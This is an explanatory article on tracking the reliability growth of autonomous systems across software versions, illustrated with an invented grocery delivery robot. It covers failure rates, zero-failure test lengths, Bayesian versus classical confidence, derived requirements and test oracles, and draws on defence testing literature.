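# Reliability growth tracking for deployed autonomous systems

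## Background: requirements, failures and improving systems

Reliability growth tracking means recording how often each version of a system fails to meet its requirements, and estimating from the trend how reliable the system has become. Engineers developed it in the 1960s for aircraft equipment and later extended it to software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed similar methods for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal without continuous human control. These systems encounter more situations than anyone can test in advance, and their makers keep changing them.

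The small examples use an invented delivery robot, a knee-high, four-wheeled machine that carries groceries from a shop to homes in one town, along pavements and across side streets. Nobody steers it. A trained vision model marks the objects around the robot using input from cameras and a laser scanner, and a planning program then picks a path and a speed. The maker releases new software every few weeks and logs the hours driven and everything that went wrong.

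### Requirements, faults and failures

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do. For example, the robot must not hit trees or other fixed objects, and it must bring the groceries to the right door within an hour. "Dependability" covers safety, reliability, security and performing the task as intended. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

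The requirement "do not hit trees" is hard to test directly, because collisions are rare and can happen in many ways. Engineers therefore write derived requirements, which are lower-level and easier to test. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), a short paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, also uses trees as an example. A machine that hits one may not have detected it, may not have classified it as a tree, may have treated trees as passable, or may have planned a bad path. Engineers can turn each of these failures into a derived requirement, such as "detect the tree". The paper also mentions a machine that hits a tree to avoid a worse outcome, which violates the top-level requirement even though the machine met every derived one.

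A failure is an event in which the system breaks a stated requirement, so whether an event counts as a failure depends on the requirement. If the robot reaches the door after seventy minutes without touching anything, it has failed the delivery requirement but met the collision requirement. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, retells a story from Glenford Myers's 1976 book on software reliability, about a missile-detection system that raised the alarm over the rising moon. The system met a requirement to report large objects coming over the horizon, but failed a requirement to report missiles. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a failure either way, since they also count cases where the specification misdescribed the job. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, use the software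 testers' word "oracle" for the rule, program or person that scores observed behaviour against a requirement.

A fault is a defect in design, code or training that can cause failures. Suppose the robot's makers trained its vision model on summer photographs, so it often misses bare trunks. The fault is present from the first day but has no effect all summer. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when it produces an error, such as a gap in the robot's internal map where a tree stands. The robot then hits the tree only if its path runs through the gap. The same fault may cause fifty collisions or none, depending on where and when the robot drives.

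### Counting failures against use

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of hours, miles, runs or decisions over which the failures were counted. For the robot, exposure is hours driven. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. When that rate is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures. *Duane plots*, in the online statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the standard estimate of this mean as total time divided by the number of failures. A robot that hits fixed objects 20 times in 200 hours has an estimated failure rate of 0.1 per hour and a mean time between failures of 10 hours.

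A mean time between failures does not guarantee a failure-free period of that length. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of running *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A robot that averages 100 hours between collisions therefore has about a 90% chance of finishing a ten-hour day without one, and only a 37% chance of lasting the full 100 hours.

A failure rate also depends on how people use the system. The operational profile is the set of conditions and tasks the system meets in real use, and how often it meets each one. Suppose one version of the robot hits fixed objects 5 times per 1,000 hours in daylight and 55 times per 1,000 hours in the dark. If a tenth of its driving is in the dark, the overall rate is 10 per 1,000 hours. In December, when half of its driving is in the dark, the same version has a rate of 30 per 1,000 hours.

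The US military defines reliability as the ability to perform a mission without failure "under a prescribed set of conditions", as quoted in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Reliability therefore depends on how a system is used, and this is even more true of software. *Reliability Growth* points out that a piece of code responds in the same way every time it is given the same task. The randomness comes from what users and the environment demand of it.

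### What happens when engineers fix faults

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as engineers find and remove faults. US defence testers call this process "test, analyze, and fix". They run the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design, and test again to see whether the failure is gone and whether the change has caused new ones.

Suppose version 1 of the robot has four faults that make it hit fixed objects. Per 1,000 hours, poor detection of thin trunks causes 60 collisions on average, cutting corners too tightly causes 30, glass doors cause 8, and a rare timing bug causes 2. In 200 hours of driving the engineers should expect about 12 collisions from the trunk fault and 6 from the corner fault. They may see one or two from glass doors, and they will probably see none from the timing bug. Naturally they fix the trunks first and the corners next. If each version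 drives 200 hours and collisions arrive exactly as often as expected, the log looks like this:

| Version | Faults remaining | Hours driven | Collisions | Estimated mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trunks, corners, glass, timing | 200 | 20 | 10 hours |
| 2 | corners, glass, timing | 200 | 8 | 25 hours |
| 3 | glass, timing | 200 | 2 | 100 hours |

The next repair will need more hours of testing first, because the glass fault appears about once in 125 hours and the timing bug about once in 500. The National Academies panel describes the same pattern in defence equipment, where earlier tests bring larger gains because the faults that cause frequent failures are the most likely to turn up. Reliability also grows in steps, since the failure rate drops when engineers make a repair and does not change with further testing alone.

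No single constant rate can describe a history like this. Pooling the whole log gives 30 collisions in 600 hours, or a mean time between failures of 20 hours, but no version of the robot performed at that level. Version 1 failed twice as often as this average, and version 3 fails one-fifth as often. NIST works through a similar case, a 1,500-hour test with eight failures. The first three came within 145 hours, while the last three followed gaps of 256, 401 and 287 hours. Dividing total time by failures gives a mean of about 187 hours. A growth model, which describes statistically how the failure rate changes as exposure and fixes accumulate, estimates 333 hours at the end of the test. This estimate is closer to the recent gaps, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the improvement.

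The latest version alone provides very little data. Version 3 has had two collisions in 200 hours, but a robot with a true mean time between failures of just 50 hours would have two or fewer collisions in that period about 24% of the time. It is tempting to include data from the older versions because they account for most of it.

Changes do not always improve reliability. A robot updated to climb kerbs, for example, may well start falling off them. Cusick reproduces an idealised curve for software in which the failure rate falls during testing, then spikes after each change made during operation. The National Academies panel adds that a more advanced configuration can be less reliable than the previous one if its new functions introduce more failures than the repairs removed.

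### Two meanings of confidence

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough "justified confidence" in it to authorise its use. The confidence they need depends on the risks and benefits, and the evidence must be strong enough to justify it. Statisticians quantify confidence in two ways that are easily confused.

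A classical confidence level describes how reliably a test procedure would catch a system that falls short. If a robot drives 300 hours without a collision, its makers can claim a mean time between failures of at least 100 hours at 95% confidence, because a robot whose true mean was exactly 100 hours would pass such a test only about 5% of the time.

Bayesian confidence is the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence and what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose an assessor thinks the robot's mean time between failures is equally likely to be 100 hours or 1,000 hours. After the same 300 failure-free hours, the probability that it is 1,000 hours is about 94%. If the assessor had started by giving 1,000 hours only a 10% chance, the same evidence would have raised that to about 62%. The classical confidence is 95% in both cases, which shows that it is not the probability that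 the robot meets its target.

### Where growth tracking came from

In 1962 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared failure data from five types of equipment, including aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Growth Models*. He plotted cumulative failure rate against cumulative operating time on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that quite different machines improved at remarkably similar rates, and proposed using the line to monitor a project and plan the rest of it. The pattern had no statistical theory behind it until the 1970s, when Larry Crow developed one at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. Engineers could then put confidence intervals on their estimates and check whether the model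 fitted.

Crow's model became the usual one in US defence acquisition, the process by which the military develops and buys equipment. The military had reason to want it, because many systems were falling short of their reliability requirements. The Defense Department estimated that 41% of operational tests of major systems met those requirements between 1985 and 1990, and only 20% did between 1996 and 2000. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 systems evaluated for Congress from 2006 to 2011 fell below their reliability threshold, and that the department cancelled none of them. In June 2011 the Army ordered managers of its largest programmes to put reliability growth curves into their plans and contracts, so that a shortfall might show up early enough to be addressed.

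Reliability engineering was slow to cover software. Cusick found that a 361-page military reliability handbook from 1968 does not contain the word "software". Hudson had published a first software reliability model in 1967, and in 1971 Jelinski and Moranda were building models for a US Navy data system. They met considerable doubt, and contractors often replied that their software did not fail. John Musa of Bell Labs helped turn the separate models into a working method with a paper in 1975. He later added the operational profile, so that testers could use a program's functions in the same proportions as its users would.

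Autonomous systems raised the problem again. The US defence department's test office held its first workshop on testing them in 2015, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* page. A year later Tate and colleagues, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, considered the hardest case, a machine that keeps learning after deployment. Its behaviour on the same input can change from month to month, so in practice testing may never end. They recommended that developers collect and keep performance data from the start of development, continue testing in use, and recertify learning systems periodically. By 2019 Tate described the aim as a "time series of evidence of increasingly dependable behavior", which is very nearly a definition of a growth record.

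Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, applied such models to self-driving cars, arguing that testing one unchanging configuration for long enough was infeasible. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise calls for iterative evaluation as a system's capabilities grow.

This history leaves open how much we can infer about a new version from its predecessors' data. When the robot's maker ships version 4, the log holds 600 hours from versions 1 to 3 and none from version 4.

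## What a final test shows and what a growth record can add

The maker could ignore the old log and judge version 4 by a qualification test alone. In such a test, engineers freeze one version at the end of development, and testers run it against pass criteria set in advance. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of runs.

### How long a faultless test must be

Exposure here is the number of runs. A run is one trip from the shop to a customer's door, and it fails if the robot hits a fixed object. If every run has the same probability *p* of failing and no run affects another, the probability that the robot gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

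Suppose the robot must fail in fewer than 1% of runs. The testers want to catch a robot that misses this target, so they make the test long enough that a robot with *p* = 0.01 would pass only 5% of the time. For a classical confidence level *C*, that means solving (1 − p)^n = 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With *C* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.01, the answer is 298.07, so the test needs 299 runs with no failures allowed. If testers allow one failure, it needs 473 runs.

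At 95% confidence and small *p*, the formula gives roughly 3/p runs, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. A robot making twenty deliveries a day could finish the 299 runs for *p* = 0.01 in fifteen days, which fits between two software releases. The 2,995 runs for *p* = 0.001 would take five months, and by then the maker would have replaced the version under test several times.

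A test that allows no failures also rejects many good robots. A robot with a true *p* of 0.005 has half the failure rate the target allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even a robot with a *p* of 0.001 fails the test about one time in four. A maker who wants to pass comfortably therefore needs a robot far better than the target requires.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same formula to produce a well-known figure for self-driving cars, which Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In 2013 human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To claim at 95% confidence that a self-driving car has no higher a fatality rate, its maker needs 275 million miles of driving without a fatality.

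A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 250 miles a day, could cover it in about a year, but the company would have to put the cars into service before it had the evidence and leave the software unchanged for the whole year. A fatal crash would spoil the count and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the company would then have to redesign or update the car, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

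### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation sets much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted one as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over thirty years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each adding its own risk.

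In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* what it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would not be enough to distinguish this system from one ten times worse. With a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, they would need three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

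Growth tracking draws on failures from every earlier version, but it can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it. The line implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, the estimates for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, and that testers can run a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years. These estimates assume that a line fitted to six early repairs holds for all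 later ones, which is very generous to the growth model.

Littlewood and Strigini measured how quickly returns diminish once engineers have removed the frequent faults, as the robot's engineers did with the trunks and corners. In test data from a military command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and testing had by then taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but the total running time was 70 times that. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

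They then consider the best possible test result, a period *t*₀ with no failures. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability of a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should expect a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion such hours or start with strong beliefs about the failure rate. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million-hour figure before the test.

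These results do not rule out growth tracking for ordinary targets. Littlewood and Strigini thought growth models could already give accurate predictions for much software, provided the goal was modest and the test cases resembled real use. The delivery robot's 1% target is modest in this sense, but its makers could show just as well that they had met it by testing only the final version. A growth record is most useful for intermediate targets, where testing the final version would take too long but older versions have failed often enough to show a trend.

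### What a final test does well

Results from a frozen version describe the program that customers will get. If that program is version 4, the test runs all use version 4, so evaluators don't have to argue that it resembles version 3 or that the last repair worked.

Fixing the criteria beforehand guards against selective reporting. A robot with *p* = 0.01 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test once, but if its maker can try ten times and report only the best attempt, the chance rises to about 40%. Developers also improve their chances if they choose afterwards which runs to count, or decide that a parked bicycle the robot hit was not a fixed object. Independent testing also helps, because the testers have less to lose from a bad result. In US defence programmes, organisations separate from the developer run the operational tests. A growth record has none of these protections unless somebody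 adds them, since the developers usually keep it themselves while the system is changing.

A final test can be short because it has a narrow purpose. According to Tate and Sparrow's *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), developmental testing in US defence programmes is supposed to establish how a system performs across its whole range of conditions. Operational testing then confirms that the intended users can carry out their missions with it. Operational testing of a fighter aircraft needs only a few scenarios, such as one against one, two against two and two against four. This depends on the developmental tests having covered the full range of conditions.

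### Why autonomy strains it

Tate and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, doubt that testers can cover the range of conditions an autonomous system will face. They compare it with a car tyre. Nobody can test a tyre on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and bend, but engineers know from physics which conditions matter and how grip varies with them, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and calculate the rest. This method, called design of experiments, works only when testers know which conditions are important, there are not too many of them, performance varies smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it is likely to change sharply.

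The delivery robot is harder to test than the tyre. If ten conditions affect its driving, such as light, rain and crowding, and each has four possible settings, there are more than a million combinations. A test of 299 runs covers at most 0.03% of them. The 299-run result still bounds the overall failure probability, however many combinations there are, if testers draw the runs at random from the robot's real deliveries. But a combination that comes up once in 10,000 deliveries has only a 3% chance of appearing in the test, and that combination may be the one with a child lying in the road. Testers also may not yet know what the real deliveries will be like.

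Smoothness is the harder condition to replace. A tyre that grips well at 5 °C and at 15 °C will also grip well at 10 °C, but a vision model that detects a trunk in shade and in sunlight may still miss it when the shadow of a railing falls across it. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a conference briefing, includes a "non-smooth or fractal response" among the features that make a system's behaviour unpredictable. It also describes a partial remedy, a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that fits a statistical model to simulated runs, finds the regions where performance changes steeply, and assigns extra tests to them. The Department of Defense still counts unknown performance in untested scenarios among the problems that black-box AI components cause.

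Requirements that prohibit something are even harder to verify. A marksman can show that he can hit a target by hitting it, but no demonstration can show that a machine will never do something. Tate and Sparrow note that armies do not try to prove that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Armies instead rely on selection and training, and accept reasonable confidence. An autonomous weapon may need convincing evidence that it will never shoot a civilian, because its designers now do much of what training did for the soldier.

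A system can also change after its final test. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, observe that testers have traditionally asked how good a system is today, but if it keeps learning in use, they also have to predict what it might become. Ordinary software updates raise a milder version of the problem. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in the 2017 version that Tate and Sparrow quote, requires new testing after any change to a system that has completed its initial operational test. The directive does not specify how much testing, and Tate and Sparrow admit that nobody yet knows how to determine how much is enough.

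### The argument for a record of improvement

Tate's 2019 paper on assured dependability addresses these difficulties with evidence that testers gather throughout a system's development and use. Tate would remove the divisions between developmental, operational and acceptance testing and have testers continually compare the system's behaviour with its goals, from the top-level ones down to the derived requirements. A certifying authority would use the resulting time series to license the system within stated limits, which can widen as the evidence grows. Tate and Sparrow suggest that a history of improving performance and disappearing failure modes gives a kind of assurance that a pass or fail on a final test at the end of development cannot.

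It is easy to agree with this without noticing that it appeals to several quite different kinds of evidence.

One benefit of a growth record is that it covers more operation, in more varied conditions, than a final test. A 299-run test in June includes no snow, no bare trunks and no Christmas market, whereas two years of logs include all of them twice. Tate and colleagues give particular weight to good responses in situations that nobody foresaw, as one would when judging a human trainee, and more of these situations arise in two years than in two weeks. However, an older version drove through the snow, and the engineers may have retrained its vision model since, so those results may not apply to the current version.

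The record also shows how good the engineers are at repairs, which a final test does not, although the maker will go on repairing the robot for years. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for development methods that also fits this case. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no view should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten clean repairs that is 11/12, or 92%, but the chance that the next ten repairs all succeed is 11/21, barely better than even. One bad repair can also outweigh ten good ones, since nothing limits how much damage a new fault can do.

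A forecast tests the engineers' understanding better than a falling curve drawn through past results, which anyone can produce. Suppose the robot's engineers, having seen version 2 collide eight times in 200 hours, predict that version 3 will collide at most three times in the next 200, and it collides twice. If their repair to the cornering had done nothing, version 3 would still average eight collisions, and would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time. A successful prediction that would probably have failed if the engineers were wrong is much stronger evidence for an assessor than an explanation of the same two collisions given afterwards. Tate and Sparrow want this attitude throughout testing. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, they propose to call a system dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to show that it is not, and failed. They complain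 that current practice aims for the minimum amount of testing that can support a pass.

The last question is whether the system behaved well for the right reasons. If the robot slows down near schools, it may be detecting children, or its vision model may have learned to react to the yellow signs nearby. Either robot would pass every test near a school, but only the one that detects children would also slow down for them in a park. Tate's briefing argues that testers should care about reasons because knowing them helps predict behavior in situations that nobody will test. It gives the example of a steering system built by the chip company NVIDIA. An analysis of which pixels influenced the steering found that the system almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that marked where the road was not.

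This is the most ambitious and least secure part of the argument. Haugh and colleagues warn that a complete description of a network's internal state is usually too complex to understand, but that too few measurements will not support an explanation. A system that reports its own reasons does not solve the problem, because testers then have to check the reports.

Only the evidence about repairs and forecasts strictly needs a history. Testers could widen a frozen version's exposure by running it longer and in more places, and could measure its internal states during a single test. Whether old logs are a good substitute for a longer final test therefore depends partly on cost and on how many test runs a history is worth.

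### How much a history is worth

Bayes' theorem gives an answer in a simple case. Suppose version 4's failure probability per run is either 0.001 or 0.02. The requirement is again a probability below 0.01, so only 0.001 meets it.

Suppose two makers each have such a robot. The first has a patchy log, with repairs that didn't hold and forecasts that missed, so an assessor gives the better value a prior probability of 0.2. The second maker's repairs have held and its forecasts have come true, so the assessor starts at 0.8. Both robots then take the same test. A robot with the better value completes 100 runs without a failure with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. For the worse value, the probability is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133. The better robot is therefore 6.8 times as likely to complete the test without a failure, and such a result multiplies the odds in favour of the better value by 6.8.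 For the first maker, those odds rise from 0.25 to 1.7, which is a probability of 63%.

| Test result | Probability of the better value, patchy history | Probability of the better value, good history |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | 80% |
| 100 runs, no failures | 63% | 96% |
| 299 runs, no failures | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 100 runs, one failure | 8% | 57% |

If the town requires 90% Bayesian confidence before it lets a robot onto the pavement, only the second maker, which has the better history, passes after 100 faultless runs, but both pass after 299. Their prior odds differ by a factor of 16, and each faultless run multiplies the odds by about 1.02, so the first maker needs 144 extra faultless runs to make up for its worse history. To reach 95%, the second maker needs 82 runs and the first needs 226. The extra runs are a week of driving for a delivery robot, so a cautious town might reasonably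 ignore the logs and insist on the longer test.

A good growth record can add more when failures are rarer. If both candidate failure rates are a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001 and 0.00002, 299 faultless runs leave the two assessments almost unchanged, at 20.1% and 80.1%. Raising the lower assessment from 20% to 80% would take about 146,000 faultless runs. A record that justified starting at 80% would therefore be very useful, but the assessor has to check where the 0.8 came from. If earlier versions completed only a few thousand runs each, their logs could not have distinguished such rates either, and the confidence must rest on something else, such as a reliable repair process or an independent emergency brake.

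A robot's history also matters more when the candidate failure rates are close together. If the rates were 0.001 and 0.002, the same 299 runs would raise the probability that the robot with the patchy history has the lower rate only from 20% to 25%.

Zhao and colleagues found that the evidence needed on road deaths also depends on prior belief. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst wherever the assessor cannot justify a belief. An assessor who is already 90% sure that autonomous cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

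The bottom row of the table shows the danger of relying on a growth record. After a failure in the first hundred runs, the robot with the good history still looks more likely to be sound than not. That may be correct, or the last update may have broken something and the old record may be leading us to discount the failure. Even a short test protects well against large regressions. If an update had raised the failure probability to 0.05, a hundred runs would expose it more than 99% of the time. But a short test does very little to protect against a new fault that is rare and severe.

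### What the argument depends on

The example simply assumed that a good log justifies a prior of 0.8. In the 2019 briefing, Tate remarks that "a pile of evidence is not an argument", and the same goes for a pile of logs. An assessor who wants to rely on one has to be able to defend the following claims:

- The engineers scored every version against the same requirements, with oracles that did not change or whose changes they can correct for.
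- The log contains every failure and all the exposure, including the runs of versions that the maker abandoned.
- The conditions in which the earlier versions ran resemble those of future use, or the assessor knows how they differ.
- Improvement on derived requirements, such as detecting trees, goes together with fewer of the serious failures that people care about.
- The new version has enough in common with the old ones for their results to carry over, and its repairs have not introduced new faults.
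- The engineers wrote down their forecasts before they saw the results.
- The system does not change after approval without the record showing it.

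## Turning requirements into a record that can be compared over time

Engineers do much of the work of keeping a comparable record before the first test run. Before starting the log, they state what the robot must do, derive testable requirements, choose an oracle for each, and equip the robot to take the measurements the oracles use.

### Stating the requirement

The requirement "The robot must not hit trees" doesn't specify, for example, whether brushing a hedge counts, or whether a branch falling on the robot does. If the engineers settle such cases one at a time as they come up, they will judge version 5 against a different requirement from version 1, and probably nobody will notice.

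The requirement to avoid hitting trees also needs to be paired with a requirement to make deliveries, because a robot that never leaves the shop would meet the first. Tate and colleagues cite a result from theoretical computer science that any claim about dependable behaviour can be broken down into claims about what will not happen and claims about what must eventually happen. The robot's record therefore needs to include both collisions and deliveries, since a new version can improve on one by getting worse at the other.

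The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes two opposite mistakes in writing requirements, using the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers who know little about autonomy may specify the arm's behaviour in great detail. This produces conflicting rules, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", or a list of objects to avoid that cannot include everything the arm might encounter. Or they may remove every behavioural requirement as untestable and keep only the top-level one, which gives the designer almost no guidance.

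The guidebook recommends stating what the system should do and leaving out how, unless the method matters. It also recommends asking for the minimum capability needed, using measurable goals, checking for conflicts, and recording which decisions belong to the system and what operating conditions the engineers assumed. Leaving out the method also helps a growth record, because a requirement such as "Stay 30 cm clear of trunks" can remain in use through several redesigns. "Slow to walking pace near trees" suits a robot with weak brakes, but it becomes pointless once version 6 has better ones, and its trend stops there.

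### Five ways to hit a tree

A collision with a tree can begin at any stage between the camera and the wheels. The delivery robot's engineers might write one derived requirement for each stage:

| What happens | Derived requirement | What the engineers need to record |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not see the tree | Detect every trunk within half a second of its coming into view | Camera and laser data, and the time of each detection |
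| It sees something but does not recognise it | Label the trunk as a fixed object | Every label the vision model gives it, with times |
| It recognises the tree but thinks it can drive through | Mark the trunk's position as blocked | The robot's internal map |
| It knows the way is blocked but plans badly | Choose a path at least 30 cm from anything blocked | The planned path and the path driven |
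| It chooses to hit the tree | Hit a fixed object only to avoid hitting a person | The alternatives the planner considered, and how it ranked them |

The half-second limit in the first row follows a pattern in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019). A requirement to "detect visible obstacles" becomes testable once it has a deadline, because a tester can then identify when the sensor has failed.

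The last row is awkward because the robot breaks the top-level requirement without any malfunction. The engineers could rewrite that requirement to allow such a collision, but they should do so before testing. It is safer to count every collision and record the apparent reason in a separate column.

Derived requirements usually need their own measure of exposure. Collisions can be counted per hour, but detection failures are more naturally counted per tree the robot passes. Suppose the robot passes 5,000 trees in 200 hours, fails to detect 100 of them, and hits only 12 because most of the missed trees are not in its path. The detection failure rate is then 2% per tree, and engineers can estimate it from 100 failures, compared with 12 for the collision rate. They still have to show that missing fewer trees leads to fewer serious accidents.

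### A truck at a stop sign

The companion volume to the 2016 framework by Tate and colleagues sets out a fuller procedure, which David Scheidt and Christine Piatko wrote. They present it as a concept that still needs research, and illustrate it with an autonomous tractor-trailer that carries goods over long distances. It has six steps:

1. Specify the whole system. The truck must stop within a set distance of a red light and arrive on time, and its operators may use it on public roads but not off them.
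2. Specify the decisions. The truck must decide to stop at a stop sign, and must decide to move off only if the way is clear.
3. List what can change. Poor light or a damaged sign may hide the instruction, other drivers react to the truck, and drivers in Rome have different habits from drivers in Columbus.
4. Divide each decision among components. Stopping at a sign requires the truck to locate itself, detect the sign and the painted line, track the cars around it and plan where to halt.
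5. Assign tests to each component. Mathematical proof might suit part of the path planner, while sign detection needs laboratory and road tests.
6. Map the dependencies, so that engineers know how good each component's output must be for the next component to work.

The sixth step is especially useful for a growth record. In the truck example, the sign detector must find a stop sign at 50 metres with a probability above 99.999%. The next component must then locate the sign to within one cubic metre, although the decision to stop can tolerate an error of two cubic metres. If an update raises the error to 1.5 cubic metres, the locating component no longer meets its requirement, but the truck should still stop correctly. Engineers who log only missed stop signs would not see that the update had used up half the margin between the two limits.

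These figures are only illustrations, but they show how easily a derived requirement can become untestable. Showing a 99.999% detection rate at 95% classical confidence takes about 300,000 stop signs without a miss, by the formula for a faultless test. Another entry in the truck's table requires complete certainty about whether other traffic has stopped, which no number of tests can establish.

Components that pass separately can also fail when combined. Scheidt and Piatko describe a delivery drone that has one approved component for finding its position and another for planning paths around fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Neither approval covers a car coming along the road, so the combined system needs a further requirement to detect and avoid moving vehicles. That requirement would not appear in either component's record.

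### What an oracle consists of

Tate and colleagues divide an oracle into three parts: a standard for good behaviour ("the answer key"), a method for comparing what the system did with that standard ("the grader"), and a way to express the result ("the score"). For the rule about staying clear of trunks, the standard is 30 cm. The comparison might be a program that goes through the laser data ten times a second and finds the shortest distance. The score might be a pass or fail for each delivery.

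A change to any of these parts can change the results even if the robot drives exactly as before. Lowering the standard to 20 cm removes some failures. A person watching video in place of the program will miss some failures and perhaps record others that didn't happen. Scoring each tree instead of each delivery changes both the failure count and the exposure.

For many requirements, an oracle can judge the outcome afterwards without knowing the best action. For example, recognising that a robot has got stuck is easy, even though choosing its path across rough ground is difficult.

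Tate and colleagues distinguish three levels of oracle. The bottom level checks the design, such as whether a circuit's voltage is within limits, and the engineers who built it can write these oracles easily. The top level checks the requirements that users care about, such as avoiding accidents. The middle level checks for what people would call good driving. A car may hesitate too long at a stop sign, or brake so sharply that its passengers feel ill, without breaking a law or exceeding a design limit. Tate and colleagues expect the middle-level oracles to be the hardest to write and the most useful as evidence.

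Many middle-level oracles rely on human judgement, which can drift. Suppose reviewers watching video of version 1 catch 90% of its awkward manoeuvres, and a tired or less experienced team catches 60% of version 2's. The recorded rate of awkward manoeuvres falls by a third even if the two versions drive identically. Engineers can check for drift by mixing old clips in with the new ones, hiding the version numbers, and seeing whether the old clips get the same scores as before. Automated oracles have bugs, so engineers should test them on cases with known answers.

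### Scores that show how close it was

A pass or fail result discards the margin by which a system met or missed a requirement. If the robot must detect a trunk within 0.5 seconds, detections after 0.1 and 0.49 seconds both pass. A graded score keeps the margin, which here is the time left before the deadline, so these detections score 0.4 and 0.01 seconds. A detection after 0.7 seconds scores −0.2 seconds, and a negative score means failure.

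Margins are most useful when failures are rare. Suppose two versions each complete 100 deliveries without a collision, but the typical closest approach to a trunk shrinks from 60 cm in the first to 35 cm in the second. That gives the engineers good reason to look at what changed, even though the collision counts are the same. Tate and colleagues similarly note that small departures from the standard can help with diagnosis even when the system passes the test as a whole.

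Average margins can mislead, however. Suppose version A detects ten trees with 0.2 seconds to spare each time, while version B detects nine with 0.4 seconds to spare and the tenth half a second late. Version B has the better average, 0.31 seconds against 0.2, even though it failed once. A record of graded scores should therefore keep the failure count and the worst margins alongside the average. Margins for different requirements also have different units, so combining half a second with 30 cm requires deciding how to weight time against distance.

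### Recording how the system decided

Engineers need access to the robot's internal states to fill in the right-hand column of the tree table. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation, which means logging what the sensors delivered, how the system represented its surroundings, and how it reached a decision. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) explains why outward behaviour is not enough, using the example of a radar system that should alert a human operator to threats. If the operator keeps missing one kind of threat, the radar may not be detecting it, or the software may be misclassifying it, judging that it does not deserve an alert, or presenting the alert badly. The operator may also be overlooking the alert. Each cause needs a different repair, and several may be present at once.

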